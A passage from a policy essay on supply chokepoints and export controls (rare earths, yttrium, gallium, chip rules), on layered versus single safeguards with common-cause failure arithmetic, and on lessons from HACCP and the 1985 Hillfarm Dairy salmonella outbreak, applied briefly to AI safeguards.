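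Chip production continued, partly because Japan kept granting licences. South Korean firms also learned to purify hydrogen fluoride to the standard chipmakers need, and South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell by about three quarters between 2019 and 2020. Japanese suppliers had not recovered those sales when the two governments settled the dispute in 2023.

Photoresist was harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride because chipmakers tune each recipe to their own machines. South Korean firms bought more of it from Belgium, but a Japanese company partly owned the plant there. DuPont, an American company, agreed to make photoresist in South Korea. Japan still kept most of the photoresist market, so its restrictions weakened the hydrogen-fluoride chokepoint much more than the photoresist one.

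### The 2025 licences and the truce

In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and yttrium, and magnets that contain them. It issued the licences slowly, and within weeks Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car. Carmakers outside China still lacked a ready supply of the right magnets, despite fifteen years of warning.

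In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained Chinese material. Weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirements stayed in force throughout, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

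China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals to US* (2026). A licence rule alone can stop trade. After China announced one for gallium in July 2023, trade data available more than a year later showed no Chinese shipments to firms in the United States or the Netherlands, according to NBR's *Charting China’s Export Controls*.

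Japan is again under more pressure than most countries. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, and ordinary manufacturers soon had trouble too. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* reports that China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier.

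China's total yttrium exports fell by only 26 per cent, to 934 tonnes, so its exports to countries other than Japan must have risen from about 375 to 916 tonnes. Some of the extra yttrium may have reached Japan through those countries, although American purchases were also recovering from a very low level. Japan imported 204 tonnes from all sources in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), so it was getting some yttrium from outside China or from cargoes that left before the ban.

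Yttrium cost $9 a kilogram in China in October and between $1,150 and $1,175 abroad, according to Наумова (2026), in *FT*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Smuggling out a tonne would earn more than $1 million. This gap would probably have narrowed if smuggling were still as easy as in 2010. The World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023) suggested that diversification had arguably protected Japan from another embargo. The 2026 restrictions contradict that, at least for the heavy rare earths and yttrium.

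China can clearly cause a yttrium shortage, but it has not yet got Takaichi to retract her remarks. The Japanese government denies that the country is about to run out, though a large electronics company said it was relying on stockpiles to keep production going.

### When both sides hold a chokepoint

The United States controls much of the technology for advanced chips, and China controls materials that American factories need. USCC links a series of Chinese restrictions to earlier American measures:

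| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | Licences for graphite, December 2023 |
| Chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 2024 |
| Tariffs, February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other materials, February 2025 |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 |

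The first response took ten months to come into force, and the last three came in the same month as the American measure. The links are partly inferred, but the timing supports them.

China had prepared for this contest by studying its weak points. In April 2018 the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Days later *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under China's science ministry, began a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on others, including lithography machines, photoresist and parts for aircraft engines. The cut-off thus helped China decide which substitutes to develop. In 2020 Xi Jinping also called for making other countries' supply chains more dependent on China, to deter them from cutting off its supplies.

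When two governments can hurt each other, both have a reason for restraint. This may prevent a trade war, but it can also stop one of them from using a control it considers necessary for safety. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, to stop them from buying chips and other goods through subsidiaries. China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days later. The US suspended the ownership rule for a year as part of the truce.

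The United States was at a disadvantage in that exchange because a magnet shortage does damage sooner than a chip shortage. A car factory may stop within weeks of losing its magnets, while an AI developer without new chips can keep using the ones it has. IFP argues that concessions on chip controls would give Beijing more reason to escalate next time, but a country can refuse concessions more easily if it has enough magnets in stock.

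Retaliation has not stopped every new control. The United States issued its November 2026 rule on rented chips during the truce. China threatened countermeasures, according to a UBS note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), but still extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The extension was for only two months, so China can reconsider soon.

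### Restraint against early use

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, whose leverage formula appeared above, argue that a dominant state can keep more of its power by promising to limit how it uses that power. Other governments expect the dominant state to exploit their dependence, so they subsidise alternatives in advance and give up some of the benefits of trade. A believable promise of restraint would make those subsidies less attractive, so more countries would stay dependent.

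A single buyer faces the same choice. It should pay for a second supplier if:

yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > extra yearly cost of the second supplier

Suppose a cut-off would cost a company $200 million and a second supplier would cost an extra $10 million a year. The second supplier is worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent a year. A company that puts the chance at 2 per cent will stay with its current supplier. If an embargo elsewhere makes it think the chance is 20 per cent, it will pay for the second supplier.

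The history of rare earths after 2015 fits this argument. After China lifted its quotas, the surge in patents for rare-earth technology disappeared. Buyers remained dependent, and in 2025 China used its position to much greater effect than in 2010. Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) credits the rare-earth restrictions with winning a reduction in American tariffs. But China had only paused the restrictions, and nothing prevented it from imposing new ones. A binding promise would need an outside check, such as a treaty or allies who must agree to each cut-off. A government that accepts such a check gives up some freedom to act in an emergency.

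Restraint is also less useful when the purpose is safety, because a control on a dangerous input prevents little harm until someone applies it. A threat, by contrast, can win a concession without being carried out. A government can still limit the reaction to a control by keeping it narrow and assuring lawful buyers of supply, so that fewer customers have a reason to fund a rival supplier.

The opposing view is that a chokepoint will fade anyway, so its owner should use it while it lasts. China, for example, was already paying to build up its own chip industry before the main American export controls. Suppose buyers would become independent of a supplier in ten years, and a cut-off shortens the remaining time by two fifths. A cut-off today would be effective for six years, while one imposed seven years from now would be effective for less than two.

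Early use therefore gives more than three times as many years of control, which is a good reason to act now if the danger is already present. But if the danger first appears in year seven, an early cut-off will have ended a year earlier, while a supplier that waited can still impose one. Early use also makes buyers independent four years sooner, after which the supplier can neither restrict them nor see what they buy. The choice depends on when the harm is likely and how much a cut-off would speed up the search for substitutes, and governments can seldom estimate either well.

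A delay is enough when the goal has an end date. China needed only a few weeks of pressure to get its captain back. Software companies can use a delay to fix flaws, and negotiators could use one to finish an agreement on inspections. If the goal is to permanently keep someone from getting a fixed capability, a delay only postpones failure unless the government finds another way to stop them in the meantime.

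## Relying on one control or on several

Because chokepoints weaken, a government may want other controls behind its main one. Suppose the main control stops 90 per cent of harmful attempts. Two more, each of which stops half of the attempts that reach it, cut the fraction that gets through from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent:

fraction that gets through = 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025

This multiplication assumes that the controls are independent, so getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause defeats all three. If c is that chance and p is the fraction that gets through the rest of the time, then:

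fraction that gets through = c + (1 − c) × p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025 ≈ 0.074

| Controls in place | Fully independent | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Main control only | 10% | 14.5% |
| One extra | 5% | 9.8% |
| Two extra | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Three extra | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Five extra | 0.3% | 5.3% |

Extra layers cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent while the common cause has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. If a government with three controls added a fourth that stops half, the figure would fall from 7.4 to 6.2 per cent. Keeping the three controls and reducing the chance of the common cause from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the figure to 3.5 per cent.

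These averages also don't show how failures cluster in time. If the common cause is an agency that stops working for one year in twenty, only 2.5 per cent of attempts get through in an ordinary year, but all of them do in the year the agency isn't working. Anyone who waited for that year would have a much better chance of getting through than the average.

Layers can also catch many of the same attempts, even if they do not fail together. A second check that stops half of all attempts might stop only a tenth of those that pass the main control, because both look for the same thing. If 10 per cent of attempts pass the main control, the second check would then reduce the share that get through to 9 per cent. To value a layer, an analyst needs to know what share it stops of the attempts that pass the others.

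### Causes that defeat several layers

A shared database can cause several controls to fail together. DNA companies may have separate staff and software, but if they all check orders against the same list of dangerous genes, they will all miss any dangerous gene that isn't on it.

A political decision can also weaken several controls at once. The 2024 White House framework covered both companies that sell DNA and makers of machines that synthesise it, and a single presidential order in May 2025 called for the whole framework to be replaced. In Iran, inspectors could check on nuclear material in several ways, including taking samples and comparing records with what they found. Since the war of June 2025, they have been unable to do either at the bombed sites.

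Different controls may also depend on one agency. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences for chip exports and wrote the new rule on rented computing power. A staff shortage there could weaken both.

Layering safeguards is usually called "defence in depth". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that this takes more than duplication. It recommends layers with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or map can't defeat them all. A government could apply the same idea by checking sellers' reports against physical measurements from an agency with its own budget.

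### How food makers choose a critical control point

Food makers have decades of experience in deciding how far to rely on one step, using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The international food code, *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), defines a critical control point as a step where a business applies a measure essential to controlling a significant hazard.

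The business first draws a diagram of its production process, checks it against the actual plant, and lists the hazards at each step. A hazard is significant if it is reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level without control. For each significant hazard, staff then ask these questions at every step:

- Can general hygiene, such as cleaning, control the hazard well enough? If so, the step isn't critical.
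- Is there a control for the hazard at this step? If not, staff move on to later steps.
- Will a later step remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, the later step is the critical one.
- Can this step do so? If it can, it is a critical control point. If not, the business has to change the step, the process or the product.

Sometimes two steps have to work together. Cooking kills the active cells of some bacteria but leaves their spores alive, so cooling may be a second critical control point that keeps the spores from growing.

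Pasteurisation is the critical step for raw milk. *Of Microbes and Milk* (Lecos, 1986) explains that most dairies heat the milk to at least 161°F (about 72°C) for at least 15 seconds and then cool it quickly. Bacteria can get into raw milk from a cow, a farm worker or a tanker. Heating comes after all of these, so the dairy doesn't need to know where the bacteria came from.

About 99 per cent of the milk Americans drank was pasteurised, yet about 95 per cent of milk-related food poisoning incidents over the previous thirty years involved unpasteurised milk. Incidents were therefore more than a thousand times as common per glass of raw milk. *Outbreak of Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Linked to Commercially Distributed Raw Milk* describes 171 cases in 2023 and 2024 linked to raw milk from one California farm, most of them in children and teenagers.

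In the early twentieth century, milk products caused about a quarter of American disease outbreaks from food or water, according to the website Real Raw Milk Facts. It attributes the improvement in milk safety since then mainly to pasteurisation, but also to better sanitation and temperature control.

*General Principles of Food Hygiene* says that HACCP won't work unless a business already has good general hygiene. A clean plant is especially important after pasteurisation, because heating can't kill bacteria that enter later. The code also requires a measurable limit at each critical point, such as a minimum temperature, and a written plan for food produced outside that limit. Someone other than the person who monitors the step should verify the results.

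### Salmonella in pasteurised milk

In the spring of 1985, thousands of people in Illinois and nearby states fell ill after drinking low-fat milk from Hillfarm Dairy, near Chicago. According to Lecos, laboratories confirmed 16,284 cases of salmonella. The infection directly caused two deaths and contributed to four or five others. *Massive outbreak of antimicrobial-resistant salmonellosis traced to pasteurized milk* (Ryan, Nickels and colleagues, 1987) gives two survey estimates of the number of people affected, about 169,000 and 198,000, both more than ten times the number of confirmed cases.

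Hillfarm had a good reputation, and its pasteurisation equipment seems to have worked. A 22-person task force estimated that raw milk would have needed about a trillion bacteria per millilitre for even a few to survive the heating, a level that doesn't occur in practice. It suspected a steel pipe, about ten feet long, that connected the raw-milk pipes to those for pasteurised skim milk. Valves at each end were supposed to keep the raw and pasteurised milk apart.

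To test this theory, investigators put coloured water in a raw-milk tank and clear water in the skim-milk tank. When they started the pump, they found a mixture of the two in the connecting pipe. The pump created enough suction to draw contaminated milk from that pipe into the skim milk, which the dairy then blended with whole milk to make low-fat milk. Hillfarm pasteurised the ingredients before blending them but not afterwards. Its ice cream was probably safe because the dairy pasteurised the ice cream mix after blending.

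The explanation is incomplete because low-fat milk produced on 8 April was also contaminated, although workers had disconnected the pipe on 3 April. Someone reconnected the pipe on the evening of 7 April, but another employee said he removed it again before production began. Reprocessed milk or a badly cleaned pipe fitting may have contaminated the milk instead. The task force never found the outbreak strain in the plant and couldn't establish the full chain of events.

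The state's inspector general, Jeremy Margolis, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Faulty Valve Linked to Cases of Salmonella*, "This wasn't a failure of the pasteurization process." He was right about the heating, but the outbreak shows that even a very strong step gives no protection against a hazard that enters after it. Bacteria can survive heating or enter after it, and these are alternative routes on a route map, so a blocking set must block both.

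The checks after pasteurisation were also too slow or too weak. Milk usually reached the shops within two days, but the state health department didn't issue its first warning until 1 April, twelve days after the dairy produced the first bad batch. By then there were at least 300 suspected cases. A test for phosphatase, an enzyme that pasteurisation destroys, can reveal raw milk in a finished product. But GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, found no method for detecting phosphatase below the limit in the milk standards. The test might therefore have missed a small leak of raw milk.

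Hillfarm was the only milk supplier to 217 supermarkets, which is why a fault in one plant could affect so many people. Relying on one supplier also made the outbreak easier to stop, because the company could end production of the contaminated milk by closing that plant, as it did on 9 April.

### The risks of a single bottleneck

A strong control can make people careless about everything else. American dairies historically didn't worry about dangerous bacteria in their products, according to the trade magazine Dairy Foods. They had some warning, since *A Multistate Outbreak of Infections Caused by Yersinia enterocolitica* linked a 1982 outbreak in three southern states to pasteurised milk. The problem continued after Hillfarm. Following another salmonella outbreak in Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2000, inspectors found that milk at the dairy involved could have become contaminated after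 pasteurisation, according to *Multidrug-resistant Salmonella Typhimurium Infection from Milk Contaminated after Pasteurization*.

False assurance can also cancel part of a control's benefit. Suppose the main control stops 90 of 100 attempts and ordinary vigilance stops five of the remaining ten. If people stop being vigilant because they trust the main control, all ten get through. The control's records would not show this loss, because the control would still stop 90 attempts.

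Governments may also neglect routes that are rarely used but can cause severe harm. Suppose a common route carries 95 per cent of the expected harm and a rare one carries 5 per cent. If a control removes 95 per cent of the harm from the common route, that route still carries 4.75 per cent of the original total, and the rare route accounts for more than half of what remains. Officials who judge success by the number of attempts they stop may hardly notice the rare route.

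A single control is also a tempting target. Someone who broke into a system that can switch off AI chips could disable many companies' computers at once. A firm that wanted to keep out competitors would need to influence only one licensing office. Officials can abuse a single control too, as the Illinois sheriff did when he pressed the card networks to cut off Backpage. Adding controls helps only if different people run them. If one official can order every bank, web host and card network to refuse a customer, the official has more power than before and the customer still has no other provider to use.

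### Why it can still make sense to concentrate

Spending on the strongest control often does more good than adding a weak one. If a control stops 90 per cent of 1,000 attempts, 100 get through. Raising its rate to 95 per cent would stop 50 more, as many as adding an independent layer that catches half of the remainder. A layer that catches a tenth of the remainder would stop only ten more. If all three options cost the same, the last is a poor choice.

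More checks also inconvenience more lawful customers. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful orders, and one flag is enough to hold up an order, together they hold up about 3 per cent.

Responsibility is also clearer when one step is critical. With five agencies involved, each may assume that another will catch a mistake. *General Principles of Food Hygiene* calls for a designated person with the knowledge and authority to act on the monitoring results at each critical point, and it lists more effective use of resources as a benefit of HACCP. It also requires general hygiene and a second person to verify the results, so it does not support a business spending everything on one machine.

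The arguments for concentrating on one control are strongest when extra layers would fail for the same reasons as the main one. An extra layer that covers a different weakness may be worth having even if it is modest. The enormous margin in Hillfarm's pasteurisation did not help, but heating the blended milk again would probably have prevented most of the illness.

### Layered safeguards for AI

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants use layered safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds that technologies protected this way tend to be complex, face uncertain threats and have severe consequences if they fail. It proposes layered safeguards for advanced AI as well.

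*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, explains that AI developers use several safeguards because each technique has limitations. It illustrates this with a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places, which again assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, extends the idea beyond AI companies to society as a whole. It argues that technical safeguards may fail and that some risks appear only once people use a system in the real world. The measures it adds include DNA screening, plans for responding to cyberattacks, and teaching people to judge AI-generated media. Some of these make an attack less likely, while others limit the damage or speed up recovery.

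The report calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI risks. Studies of disasters, climate and health suggest that similar measures reduce vulnerability, but those fields deal with different hazards.

Some individual safeguards have better evidence. The report cites research in which removing harmful material from a model's training data was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added later. That result helps compare the two safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often both would fail together. So nobody can yet add AI's layers to the table of independent and common-cause failures with real numbers.

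The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infection although none is perfect. It adds that defence in depth is unlikely to be sufficient on its own. The comparison supports trying several measures, but it leaves out that people, unlike a virus, can study the safeguards and look for the weakest.

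Releasing a model's weights is a clear example of a common cause because it weakens several layers at once. According to the 2026 report, it makes the built-in safeguards easier to remove and the model's use harder to monitor. Theft of the weights would have the same effect, though the report identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. DNA screening would still work because it depends on what a customer orders, not on which model the customer used. That makes it a more valuable second layer than another safeguard inside the same model.

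### When one control is enough

Whether one control is enough depends on how many failures are tolerable. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year and a government will accept one success in ten years. A single control can then let through no more than one attempt in 10,000.

It is hard to prove that a single control almost never fails. If it passes n realistic tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Two independent controls that each fail once in 100 attempts would give the same protection, and 300 such tests of each would support those rates. But the tester would also need good evidence that the two fail independently. Pasteurisation is easier to verify because laboratories can measure how heat kills bacteria, and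 a dairy can monitor the temperature continuously. There is no comparable measurement for a control that relies on a shop assistant's judgement.

A government could reasonably rely on one control if it passed all of these tests:

| Condition | Test | Sign that it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| No serious route avoids the control or enters after it | Ask outsiders to look for missing routes, and redo the map after any major change | Harm occurs while the control's records look normal |
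| The control is strong enough alone | Compare its measured failure rate with the tolerable rate | Test failures exceed the tolerable rate |
| Someone independent would notice a failure in time | Stage a harmless failure and time the response | Victims or journalists discover failures first |
| People can contain a failure | Practise a recall or shutdown | The product spreads faster than a warning, or people can copy it |
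| Another independent layer would cost more than the harm it prevents | Estimate the benefit with common causes included | A cheap independent check becomes available, or the possible harm grows |

Control of large AI training runs fails the fourth test once a dangerous model's weights are public. Control of fissile material does better, because a government can sometimes recover stolen uranium and nobody can copy it.

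Hillfarm showed at least two of the warning signs before 1985. It had converted a raw-milk tank to hold pasteurised skim milk and added the connecting pipe in the second half of the 1970s. Under today's food code, an equipment change like that should prompt a new hazard analysis. In August 1984, about 200 people fell ill in an outbreak that investigators later judged was probably related to the dairy's products, but the plant stayed open for another seven months.
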